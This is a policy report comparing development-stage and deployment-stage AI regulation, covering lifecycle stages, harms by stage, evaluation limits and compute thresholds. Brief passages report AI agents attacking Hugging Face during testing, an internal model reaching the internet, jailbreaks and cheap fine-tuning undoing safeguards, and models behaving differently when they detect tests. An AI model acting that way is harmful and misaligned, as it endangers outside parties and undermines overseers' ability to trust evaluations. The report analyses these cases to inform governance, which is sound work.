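# Regulating AI when it is built or when it is used: how national approaches compare

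## The stages of an AI model's life and the rules that attach to each

AI regulation is the body of laws, official orders and guidance that governments use to control how companies build, sell and use artificial intelligence. Countries differ in what they forbid and in when their rules begin to apply. Development-stage regulation covers how a company trains, tests, secures and uses a model before anyone outside the company has access to it. Deployment-stage regulation begins when a company offers a model or service to the public, or when somebody uses it for a particular purpose. Most laws mix the two, so a comparison of countries has to start with what happens to a model from data collection to widespread use.

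### From raw data to everyday use

Most of the dispute about timing concerns general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and coding agents. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) describes older predictive systems as task-specific, meaning that a developer builds each one to predict a particular outcome, almost always from examples labeled with the right answer. The developer of a program that scores loan applications, for instance, knows its purpose from the start. Because developers of general-purpose models mostly don't know in advance what the models will be used for, a government that wants to regulate by use has to wait for the uses to appear.

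The company that trains a model, called its developer, begins by collecting text, code, images and recordings from the open web, licensed archives and, increasingly, other models. In many countries, privacy and copyright law already apply at this stage. A government can also restrict the content used for training, for instance by banning material that teaches hacking or how to make biological weapons.

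The next stage is pre-training, which usually has the largest computing bill. A language model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers called weights. During pre-training, a program shows the model a stretch of text, has it predict what comes next, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve its predictions. It repeats this across trillions of word fragments, called tokens. Engineers measure the total amount of arithmetic, not its speed, in floating-point operations (FLOP). A common rule of thumb estimates this total by multiplying the number of weights by the number of tokens and then by six, so training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The total is called the model's training compute, and several laws use it to identify the largest models.

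Pre-training leaves a model that can continue a text but does not reliably follow instructions. Further training, called post-training or fine-tuning, shapes the model with sample answers and rewards for good results. It can change what the model is able to do as well as how politely it responds. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million hours of processor time to pre-train and post-train its V3 model, released in December 2024. According to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026), DeepSeek's R1 model, released the following month, showed how post-training could produce strong reasoning.

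Developers test models throughout development, most heavily towards the end. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves, such as whether it can find flaws in software or will help with a dangerous request. Many developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, also publish a safety framework, a written plan for finding, measuring and reducing severe risks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve of these frameworks, from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Korean firm Naver. The elements they share apply at different stages. Capability thresholds define which test results would call for new precautions, security measures are needed as soon as the model's weights exist, and deployment measures apply when people get access.

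Once a model works, its developer's staff can use it to write code or do research, perhaps for months before release, without the public knowing about it. This is called internal use, and whether a country's law covers it is one of the harder questions in the field. The company survey in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, which grades AI companies on safety, has six questions on outside testing before deployment and three separate questions on internal deployments.

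A developer may next open the model to a limited group, such as business partners, outside testers or a government laboratory. Public release then takes one of two main forms. With a hosted service, the model stays on computers that the developer controls, and users send requests over the internet. The developer can watch for abuse, correct faults or withdraw the model. With open weights, the developer publishes the numbers that make up the model. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run and alter it, and the developer cannot recall it. Some releases fall between these two forms, and a group of experts convened by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2024) concluded that it was no longer accurate or productive to treat release decisions as an ideological debate.

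The deployer is the organisation that uses a model in a product or in its own work. A bank that builds a chatbot on somebody else's model is a deployer, while a developer that runs its own chatbot is both. A deployer that retrains open weights on its own data is also doing some of a developer's work. Once in everyday use, a model encounters people and tasks that its testing did not cover. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before deployment* warns that new contexts may change a system so much that its original safety evaluations lose relevance. Developers also send models already in use back through training and testing to update them, so a rule that applies "before release" has to specify which release.

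### Why the two labels are the ends of a range

Laws are hard to sort by stage because some apply at more than one. In *4 Levels of AI safety regulation*, the campaign group PauseAI divides possible rules into four stages: hardware and algorithms, training runs, deployment, and usage. It argues that the later a government intervenes, the more risk remains. But the group concedes that legal liability has no single place in the scheme. Courts impose it after harm has occurred, yet the prospect of a lawsuit may change what a developer decides to release, or even to train. *The AI regulator's toolbox*, a survey of governance practices as of August 2024, also groups its entries by stage and notes that many are relevant at several.

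Classifying laws by stage is much easier when a law's trigger, the event that brings it into play, is distinguished from the activities it regulates. The two can be years apart. The EU's AI Act applies to companies that put high-risk systems on the market, and their duties include managing training data and monitoring performance after sale. China's rules for public-facing generative AI services also cover the data used to train them. Classifying either regime under "deployment" because of its trigger would leave out its duties on training.

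The stage of work that a duty covers does not settle when a regulator can enforce it, though the two are easy to confuse. *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (2026) sorts provisions of the AI Act, and of two voluntary frameworks from the American standards agency NIST and the international standards body ISO, by the stage at which the regulated activity takes place. By that method, the Act's article on data quality belongs with the work on data. This is a sensible way to list duties, although the paper notes that none of the three documents maps directly onto development stages. But a duty concerning training data that applies only if the company later enters a market differs a good deal from one that applies from the day training starts.

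Review before release is a check, voluntary or compulsory, that takes place after training and before outside users get access. By then the developer has made most of its technical choices and the weights exist, so someone could already steal them and staff may already be using the model. A reviewer with the right powers can still prevent its release to the public.

### Four questions for reading a law

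Four questions bring out these differences, and they work for a statute, a decree or a voluntary agreement.

The event that triggers the law is usually something a company does, such as starting a large training run, entering a market or opening a service, but it can also be a change in the evidence about risk. NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, proposed that the government track the risks of open-weight models against set thresholds and act only when the indicators justified it.

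The parties a rule can bind include developers, deployers, importers, cloud companies and individual users. A duty on deployers might not apply to a foreign developer.

In comparing what companies must do at each stage, the stages with no requirements matter as much as those with them. Legal force matters just as much, and Prabhakar and colleagues score it separately from detail because the two vary independently. Singapore's frameworks, for example, give companies detailed practical guidance that is voluntary.

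A law may give no one the power to stop the work or impose a penalty. Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025, for example, allows the government to request information, issue guidance and disclose noncompliance, but it sets no fines or criminal penalties for private companies.

An invented statute shows how the questions work in practice:

> 1. This Act applies to any company that offers users in this country a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP.
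> 2. Before first offering the model, the company shall send the AI Office a summary of the training data, the results of evaluations for cyberattack and biological-weapon capabilities, and an account of how it has protected the weights since training began.
> 3. The company shall report serious accidents to the Office within three days. A business that builds the model into a product shall tell its customers that they are dealing with an AI.
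> 4. The Office may order the company to stop offering the model, and may fine it up to 3 per cent of annual turnover for any breach.

The trigger is an offer to users in the country; the compute figure only narrows the set of models that count. The Act binds the company that makes the offer, normally the developer, and puts one light duty on deployers. Its duties fall across the stages like this:

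| Stage | What the invented Act requires |
|---|---|
| Data collection | Records good enough to summarise later |
| Pre-training and further training | Protection of the weights that the company can later describe |
| Testing | Evaluations for two dangerous capabilities |
| Internal use | Nothing, unless the company later offers the model |
| Limited access | Unclear: are invited testers "users"? |
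| Public release | Papers sent to the Office beforehand |
| Building into products | Notice to customers, from the deployer |
| Everyday use | Accident reports within three days |

On the fourth question, the Office can take a hosted model off the market and impose fines, but it cannot halt a training run or stop the developer's staff from using the model. An order to stop offering open weights would not affect copies already on other people's machines.

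The Act applies only to companies that offer a model to users in this country, but it also covers how they developed that model. A developer planning a launch must protect its weights from the first day of training, because it will later have to account for that period. A developer that trains a larger model but keeps it in-house has no duties under the Act. Small edits would change which stage the Act regulates and how strictly. As drafted, section 2 is a disclosure duty, because a company may launch as soon as it has published its documents. If the Office had sixty days to read them and the power to refuse, section 2 would become a compulsory review before release. Replacing "offers users in this country" with "trains in this country", and moving the deadlines to match, would make the law govern development directly, but it would then miss foreign models sold in this country.

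### Where governments' attention has gone

The largest attempt to find out which stages governments write about is the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*. It classifies more than 1,000 documents from a 23 March 2026 snapshot of AGORA, an archive of AI laws, regulations, standards and similar documents that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) maintains. AGORA held several hundred documents at its launch in July 2024, according to *Introducing AGORA*.

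According to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, the team compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents, then chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 to review the rest. The model scores each document from 1 to 3 on a list of topics. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) defines the scale for risks: 1 means the document never mentions the risk, 2 means it mentions the risk briefly without specific measures, and 3 means it explicitly describes measures with clear procedures, typically in a paragraph or more. The project's six stages come from the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. They are planning and design, collecting and processing data, building the model, verifying it, deploying it, and operating and monitoring it. One document can count towards several stages, and internal use has no stage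 of its own.

The documents mention risks most often in connection with deployment and with operation and monitoring, and less often with data collection. The MIT AI Risk Initiative calls this a "post-hoc framing" and interprets it as a preference for downstream controls over early intervention. Its summary ranks the stages but doesn't give a count for each, so the size of the gap is unclear.

The direction is plausible, but the result is weaker evidence than the number of documents suggests. The MIT AI Risk Initiative cautions that the collection consists mostly of US documents, the majority of them federal, and that the model tends to record coverage wherever governance language appears. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, learnbydoingwithsteven's newsletter digest of the project's April 2026 report, adds that the model did not reliably distinguish deployment from operation and monitoring,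 and often applied those stages too broadly. That error would inflate the two stages that came top. Of the documents coded as binding law, the digest puts only 44 per cent in force, with 43 per cent defunct and 12 per cent still proposals.

Mentions are also a weak proxy for rules. Hung and colleagues examined 684 US federal documents, both enacted and proposed, and found that most of those mentioning a given risk or sector gave it no more than a few sentences. Counting mentions also gives a failed bill the same weight as a statute that an agency enforces. The finding is best taken as evidence of what American officials have written, and as a reason to check the early stages of any regime carefully.

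### Comparing whole sets of rules

AGORA typically leaves out general laws that affect AI without being about it. That is reasonable for an archive, but a comparison of countries should include them, because a data-protection or cybersecurity statute may impose the only binding duty at some stage. Prabhakar and colleagues argue for comparing a country's whole portfolio of official instruments as of a stated date, and their test for coverage runs from research and design through to decommissioning. No single instrument has to cover every stage, but the portfolio as a whole should make clear who is responsible at each one.

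Looking only at a country's best-known AI law can miss other binding rules. China had no standalone national AI law by 15 August 2026, the paper's cutoff date, but it had binding rules on synthetic media, generative services and the labelling of AI content, as well as AI provisions in its Cybersecurity Law. South Korea has had a general AI statute in force since January 2026, but rights over automated decisions are in its Personal Information Protection Act. In the United States, the next administration revoked Executive Order 14110, the best-known federal instrument of 2023, in January 2025, so a comparison based on that order would be out of date.

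The result of a comparison can depend on which levels of government it covers. Prabhakar and colleagues leave out state and provincial law unless the assessor declares a different scope, which keeps national scores comparable. For the question of who regulates the training of large models, that default would exclude much of the American material, since states have passed binding laws where Congress has not. Their rule for gaps is still worth keeping. They score a provision as absent only after a defined search of the sources finds nothing, and mark it "not scorable" when the search is inconclusive. Otherwise, a government that publishes little, or publishes in a language the assessor reads badly, would appear to have no rules.

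## Which harms can be prevented at each stage

A stage without rules matters only if some harm can begin there, or if somebody has to act there to stop a harm that begins later. It therefore helps to know the earliest stage at which a harm can occur and the last point at which a rule can still prevent it, as opposed to punishing someone or paying for the damage afterwards. A rule that starts after that point is too late, however strict it is. For seven harms that come up often in the debate, the answers are roughly these:

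| Harm | Earliest stage at which it can occur | Last point at which a rule can prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Biased or mistaken decisions | Usually everyday use; internal use if the developer relies on the model to judge its own job applicants | Everyday use, before the decision takes effect |
| Fraud | Limited access, though usually public release | Everyday use, before the victim acts on the message |
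| Weapons or hacking help from a hosted model | Limited access | Everyday use, before the model answers the request |
| The same help from open weights | Limited access if testers receive copies, otherwise public release | Before the first copy leaves the developer |
| Theft of weights | Pre-training | Pre-training, then each later stage while the weights remain secret |
| Harmful action by a model under test | Further training or testing | Before the training or test run starts |
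| AI used to build a stronger successor | Internal use | Before staff give the model that work |

### Why the deadlines differ

A lending model harms nobody until a bank relies on its score. A law that regulates only the bank's use of the model can therefore prevent the harm, for instance by requiring the bank to test the model on its own applicants or have an employee check each refusal. Fraud can start once a fraudster has access to a model, but an email filter or browser warning can still stop a scam until the victim clicks, whether a person or a model wrote the message.

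How a model is released determines how late harm from weapons and hacking can be prevented. The developer of a hosted model can watch for abuse, filter requests, cut off individual users and open access gradually. OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners", at the US government's request, and released it to the public on 9 July 2026, according to Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #77*, an issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. Users can still sometimes get harmful answers by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment that Yoshua Bengio chaired with guidance from more than 100 experts. So a rule on everyday use can reduce harm from weapons and hacking but not eliminate it.

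None of those controls works once a model's weights are public. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model only to researchers who applied for them, and within a week users had posted copies on several websites. Any measure to stop an open-weight model from giving dangerous help has to be in place before the company shares the first copy. Some measures still work in every copy of the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research in which developers prevented a model from acquiring knowledge about biological threats by filtering its training data. A rule requiring such filtering would have to apply at data collection, long before anyone decides how to release the model.

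Model weights can also be stolen before release. They exist from the start of pre-training and become more valuable as training goes on, so a security rule that applies only from release leaves them unprotected for months.

A model can do damage while it is being tested if it works as an agent, meaning that it can run software and take actions on a computer network. In July 2026, OpenAI's internal agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, *AISN #79*, 2026). A review before release would have come too late to prevent the attack. Only isolating the test environment before the run started could have done so.

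The last harm in the table, which comes from using one model to develop the next, is harder to define because a coding agent that tidies up a training program might or might not count. A model with an unnoticed fault might pass it on to its successor while writing training code, or the work might move faster than people can check it. Ben Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, considers it practical, at least in principle, to make companies evaluate a model before they use it this way, but asks who would set the criteria. Lorica is less convinced by proposals to require three to nine months of public use first, because the model would not have access to a laboratory's research tools and training systems during that time.

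### The case for starting early

Two dozen authors from AI companies, universities and research institutes wrote the white paper *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023). It bases its case for early rules on three problems.

"Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" describes an "unexpected capabilities problem": a model may be able to do dangerous things that nobody predicted or noticed. A model's overall error rate tends to fall smoothly as developers add computing power, but particular skills, such as unscrambling words or answering questions in Farsi, have seemed to appear suddenly. The paper acknowledges that other researchers dispute how sudden these jumps are. The problem remains even if those researchers are right, because users also discover abilities after release by connecting a model to new tools, retraining it on their own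 data or asking it to reason step by step.

The deployment safety problem is that developers cannot reliably stop people from misusing a model already in use. The proliferation problem is that a capability one company has paid to develop soon reaches others. Training a leading model in 2023 cost tens of millions of dollars, but running one cost far less, so criminals and hostile governments beyond any regulator's reach could use a model obtained through open release, imitation or theft. Anderljung and colleagues concluded from these problems that regulation should cover development as well as general release and later changes to the model.

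In 2023 they judged that existing models did not yet appear to have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety on the scale they had in mind. But according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

Of the three problems, though, only proliferation requires a rule before release, because nobody can get the copies back. If users keep finding new abilities in a model for years after launch, that is mostly a reason to keep monitoring it and to repeat the risk assessment, which the white paper also recommends.

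In the Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development*, David Janků argues that governments should step in even earlier, because testing before release is necessary but insufficient. Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users after its launch, and people bypassed ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release. Further training can also undo a tested model's safeguards, in one experiment for as little as $200. A company may also create a dangerous model by accident, or deliberately to study it, and someone could steal or leak the model even if the company never releases it. Janků adds that competition tempts companies to compromise on safety, citing Uber, whose engineers disabled an emergency brake on a self-driving car before it killed a pedestrian in 2018. The essay proposes that governments decide which systems are too risky to develop at all, and demand safety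 guarantees before work on other risky systems begins.

Some of the examples support this conclusion better than others. Bing and ChatGPT show that developers miss things in testing, but a regulator assessing a model that does not yet exist would have even less evidence. Theft and leaks are better evidence for Janků's view, because they can happen to a model that never reaches a release review. Security rules during training would address much of that risk without a ban on development.

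### The case for regulating use

Safety engineers have traditionally started with the setting in which people will use a machine. For a self-driving car, that means the road layout, speed limits and weather. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) call this downstream safety in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*. They contrast it with upstream work on frontier models, which examines questions that apply whatever the application, such as whether a model could evade human control.

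Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that most safety questions cannot be settled when a model is built. Their 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*, published in the newsletter now called AI as Normal Technology, gives the example of a phishing email that tells an employee about an urgent deadline and asks them to open an attachment. The text could pass for ordinary office email. The malicious part is the attachment, and the model that writes the email has no access to it. A model would therefore have to refuse to write any emails to be sure of refusing phishing emails. Similarly, in biology, most of a would-be attacker's questions would concern ordinary laboratory work, so a model that could never help an attacker would have to refuse bioengineering altogether.

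They allow for exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful however they are used, so it makes sense to train models to refuse requests for them. They also say their argument is mainly about misuse and applies less strongly to accidents. When a model attacks another company during a test, context matters just as much, but the context is the developer's own test environment, and a rule on "use" would cover it only if the law counted internal use.

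Narayanan and Kapoor's longer essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), adds that most high-risk sectors already have heavy regulation that applies whether or not a company uses AI. A hospital, for example, still has its duties to patients when software suggests the treatment. They therefore think regulators are right to concentrate on use, with some exceptions such as transparency requirements for developers.

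Regulators who write rules while a general-purpose model is being developed also have to guess how it will be used. Anderljung and colleagues partly concede this, writing that the harmfulness of a model's action may depend almost entirely on context that its developer cannot see. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI governance challenges part 2* makes the same point about generic skills such as writing. Its remedies include holding developers liable when their models directly cause harm and increasing law enforcement's capacity.

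Existing law covers some of the seven harms much better than others. A rejected borrower, for example, knows which bank to complain about. When a harm involves a developer, an application builder, a deployer and a user, it can be hard to trace it to anyone's design choice, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it is unclear whether current liability rules are adequate. When weights are stolen, or a faulty model helps to train another, there may be no deployer or customer for sector rules to apply to.

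### How each side answers the other

Cullen O'Keefe, who co-wrote the 2023 white paper, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024). He accepts that some safety measures belong with the application and its setting, but argues that others make sense at the model level, and he objects to blanket statements that exclude either. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, compares AI with aviation. American regulators approve a new aircraft before it flies, and separate rules govern who may fly it, how airlines maintain it and where it may land. On this view, AI needs rules on how it is built as well as on how it is used.

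One objection to regulating use is that the rules work best on people who obey them. A regulator can inspect hospitals and banks, but it cannot expect a criminal group to register as a deployer. Anderljung and colleagues single out such users as the ones that sector rules will miss. Narayanan and Kapoor respond that regulators can defend against attackers without identifying them, by regulating and strengthening what attackers have to get past, such as email systems or the suppliers who can screen orders for synthetic genetic material.

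In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that controls on nuclear weapons were at least somewhat enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. The techniques for building AI are well known, and open-weight models trail the most capable closed ones by a few months at most, so restrictions on release can delay the spread of a capability only by those months. A government that wanted a longer delay would have to keep extending its control to open weights, hosted access and eventually research. They recall that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

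They would rather spend on resilience, by which they mean society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm. Their examples include AI-assisted security testing for schools, hospitals and power grids, and payments to experts who report software flaws. But they concede that testing before release can help if it gives defenders time to prepare, and that American policy on resilience has so far been underwhelming.

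Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how much a delay of a few months helps. That may be enough time for software companies to fix flaws that a new model has found, which is why the Lawfare article recommends that developers use such models for repairs before hackers get them. It is probably not enough to rebuild a hospital's computer systems, and the delay achieves little if nobody uses the time. The argument also doesn't apply to accidents inside a company, which has reason to guard its model's test environment even if a rival will publish a similar model within months.

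Some sceptics of regulation already agree with the other side on that point. Lorica thinks the chance of an AI catastrophe is fairly low and would normally leave AI to existing sector laws, but supports concrete security requirements for training and mandatory reports of serious incidents involving internal models. One reason is an incident in September 2026, when a misconfigured network let an internal OpenAI model reach part of the internet. OpenAI suspended some training runs to improve its defences.

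### What tests before release can predict

Rules that apply at an early stage usually rely on tests, as do companies. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that safety evaluations help developers decide whether a model is ready to deploy and which safeguards it needs, but that a safety claim is only as sound as the evaluation behind it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which covers evidence published before December 2025, describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that test results before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice. This is partly because testers cannot anticipate every use and many tests measure the wrong thing. For example, a model may answer a multiple-choice question correctly by using a shortcut that does not work elsewhere.

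Two studies in the report show how large the gap between a model's test results and its behaviour can be. In one, researchers trained language models to sound warm and empathetic. The retrained models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their scores on standard tests stayed close to those of more reliable models. The other study covered more than 300,000 real interactions in a medical setting, where models with strong test results gave some clinically unsafe or ambiguous responses that the tests had not picked up. Models have also become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, which makes good test results harder to trust.

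Safety tests can make a model look either safer or less safe than it is in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use. The models worked as agents on long tasks and had to decide what to do when they met a warning, restriction or other obstacle. All six did worse in the tests. The comparison is OpenAI's own and covers only this kind of task, so it provides little evidence about tests for weapons knowledge. A rule that blocked release whenever a model failed a test would sometimes hold back a model that behaves acceptably in practice, and a pass would not guarantee safety.

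Developers may also have an incentive not to test their models for misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a developer that convincingly demonstrates a misuse may have no way to prevent it, and must then either release the model knowing this or hold it back. They propose having outsiders lead such tests and using the results as early warning for defenders instead of as a verdict on the model.

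A law that only requires companies to test their models leaves most of these weaknesses in place. It also matters who designs the tests, who sees the results and whether anyone compares them with what happens later. *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes OpenAI's use of fixed tests for known risks, monitoring during training and deployment, and audits in which people try to expose faults. A release review can draw on the fixed tests, the audits and any monitoring done inside the company, but not on monitoring of public use, which begins only after release.

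### Acting before or after the evidence

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the resulting problem for governments the "evidence dilemma". If they act too early, they may entrench rules that are ineffective or harmful. If they wait for conclusive evidence, people may be harmed in the meantime. The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warned in its *Preliminary Report* of July 2026 that governments that wait for clear evidence may get it too late to use it.

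Compute thresholds show that a rule written early can become outdated. Since governments began to use them, developers have found that they can also improve a model by having it do more computation while answering, which does not count toward its training total. Delay also has risks, as happened with social media. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor describe regulators as slow to act on its harms, partly because researchers cannot agree on which harms the platforms caused, a disagreement that the delay has not resolved.

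The dilemma is less severe when a government can reverse its decision. It usually can with a hosted model, because the developer can tighten access after launch, so waiting for evidence is a reasonable risk for many uses. Tightening access does not help once a model's weights have been stolen, but an unnecessary precaution against theft is a fairly inexpensive mistake. If nobody was going to steal the weights, the company has spent money on security it did not need. The same is true of isolating a test environment.

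Governments can also require incident reports and disclosure of test results, so that regulators can learn what is happening before they commit to stricter rules. Kapoor and Narayanan list transparency and auditing among the measures that people on both sides support, but add that the US federal government has not yet taken concrete action on them.

Models with open weights remain hard to regulate because wide access gives defenders better tools and keeps power from concentrating in a few companies, but could also put a dangerous model beyond anyone's control. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a compromise between these aims would work. If a government waits for proof that a particular model causes harm, copies will already have spread. Blocking publication avoids this, but the government may then never learn whether the model would have done any harm.

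## Deciding which models and companies a rule covers

A rule on AI development has to specify whom it covers before anyone can test the finished model. Most lawmakers who have written such rules have relied on training compute. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's SB 53, a law on frontier models in force since January 2026, sets the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, the same figure as President Biden's Executive Order 14110.

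### Why lawmakers chose compute

A developer can estimate a model's training compute from its plans, months before there is anything to test. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) gives early identification of models as the main reason that laws use this measure. Companies make the estimate anyway, because a large training run can use tens of thousands of chips. A developer that knows in advance that a law will apply can secure the model's weights from the first day.

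Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, say that a cloud company can confirm how much compute a training run used without seeing the model's design or data. Training also costs more as compute increases. They estimate that renting the chips for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP cost about $7 million in 2024, and about $70 million for 10²⁶, so a high threshold exempts most start-ups and university groups. These figures assume an optimistically low rental price and leave out salaries and any computing beyond pre-training.

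Training compute is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is. More compute usually makes a model better at predicting text, which usually makes it more capable, and more capable models are usually riskier, but there are exceptions at every step. Heim and Koessler therefore want to use thresholds only to select models for closer examination, and then base each model's safeguards on test results. The EU's AI Act partly allows for this, since a developer whose model is above the threshold may argue that it poses no systemic risk.

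### Six operations per parameter per token

Written as a formula, the rule of thumb for training compute is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are the model's weights. For each token, the computer multiplies each weight by a number and adds the result to a running total, which is two operations. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more operations for each weight.

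For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the sum is:

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is above the EU's line and below California's. Many newer models use a "mixture of experts" design, which sends each token through only some of the parameters, and only those enter the sum. For a model that activates 40 billion parameters per token and trains on 30 trillion tokens, it is:

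6 × (4 × 10¹⁰) × (3 × 10¹³) = 7.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This model falls below both thresholds, although it was trained on twice as much text as the first and might have as many parameters in total.

An outsider can check such figures against the hardware. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations. At that rate, a thousand chips would need about a year to reach 10²⁵, and longer in practice because real chips run well below full speed.

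Deciding which computation to count is harder. A recital in the EU's Act includes computation used to generate synthetic data and to fine-tune a model. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, partly because many different companies may fine-tune the same model. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) ask how a law should treat training runs that crash and restart, or models that keep learning after release. These questions all have workable answers, but two states with the same threshold could answer them differently and so cover different models.

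### How a capable model can stay below the line

When the EU drafted its Act, pre-training accounted for 90 to 99 per cent of training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, and total training compute was a reasonable guide to a model's ability. Then in September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained to reason at length before answering, using reinforcement learning to reward the model for good results. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that o1-mini, a far smaller version, could outperform many leading models at coding and mathematics, yet was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

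OpenAI's o3 reasoning model used ten times as much computation for reinforcement learning as its predecessor, o1. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), o3 and the older GPT-4o had roughly the same pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. But o3's overall capability score was 149, compared with 127 for GPT-4o. Counting reinforcement learning towards a model's total computation, as the EU does, only partly accounts for such differences. Redwood Research judged in *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) that extra computation was by then improving models more in reinforcement learning than in pretraining.

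Distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, can reduce training compute even further. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of the original model's abilities with 3 per cent of its training compute. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the governor signed in December 2025 also covered models distilled from a model above the threshold. To enforce this kind of clause, a regulator has to find out which models' outputs a company trained on.

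Extra computation at the time of use can also make up for less training, and no training threshold counts it. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that an ability needing 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10²⁴ in one that reasons for longer or makes many attempts. These figures are illustrative, and the trade-off will differ from task to task. Training thresholds also miss systems that run dozens of small models in parallel, each well below the threshold.

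Heim and Koessler reply that a compute threshold is still hard to evade, because a developer that trains with less compute gets a weaker model. This is true if the training method stays the same, but developers can change it. They can also change how they account for the compute they use. Toner and Fist, who ran workshops on the subject in 2023, compare this to the rule that American banks must report transactions above $10,000, which led customers to split large payments into smaller ones. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, in *Beyond FLOPs*, worry about a cruder response, in which a developer stops training just short of the threshold and releases a model with errors that further training would have removed.

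### How long a fixed threshold lasts

Even if nobody tries to evade it, a threshold becomes outdated as developers learn to get the same ability from less compute. The older standard estimate, based on models released up to 2023, was that the compute needed fell by a factor of 3 each year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looked at models from 2023 to 2025 and found a yearly factor of 16 to 60, depending on how one averages the data. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho's best guess is about 10, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50.

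Suppose a legislature sets a line at 10²⁶ because of what a model of that size can do today. If the saving is *g*-fold each year, then after *t* years the same ability takes 10²⁶ ÷ *g*ᵗ FLOP:

| Saving per year | Compute for the same ability falls to a tenth in | Compute needed after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 3.3 years | 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
| 3× | 2.1 years | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 10× | 1 year | 10²⁴ |
| 50× | 7 months | 4 × 10²² |

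California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP dates from the executive order of October 2023. Even at the older estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, an ability that took 10²⁶ FLOP then would take about 4 × 10²⁴ three years later, which is below the EU's threshold too.

These rates are uncertain because companies rarely publish their training compute, and a model can do well on benchmarks without being as useful elsewhere. The rates may also overstate what a small developer gains, because *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help more as training runs grow. But the paper extrapolates from experiments far smaller than a commercial model. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) tested combinations of public datasets and training recipes from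 2019 to 2025, also at small scale. Better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better models cut it by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, efficiency a little less than doubled each year, which is near the bottom of Ho's range.

The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. At that pace, leading developers exceed a fixed compute threshold tenfold within about 17 months of reaching it. A law with such a threshold still covers their newest models, along with a growing number of older and cheaper ones.

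Whether to raise or lower the threshold therefore depends on its purpose. Toner and Fist distinguish models at the cutting edge from models above some level of risk. A threshold meant to cover the cutting edge has to rise with the largest training runs, while one meant to catch a particular dangerous ability has to fall as training gets more efficient. A fixed threshold will not serve either purpose for long. A falling threshold would eventually cover too many developers for any regulator to keep up with.

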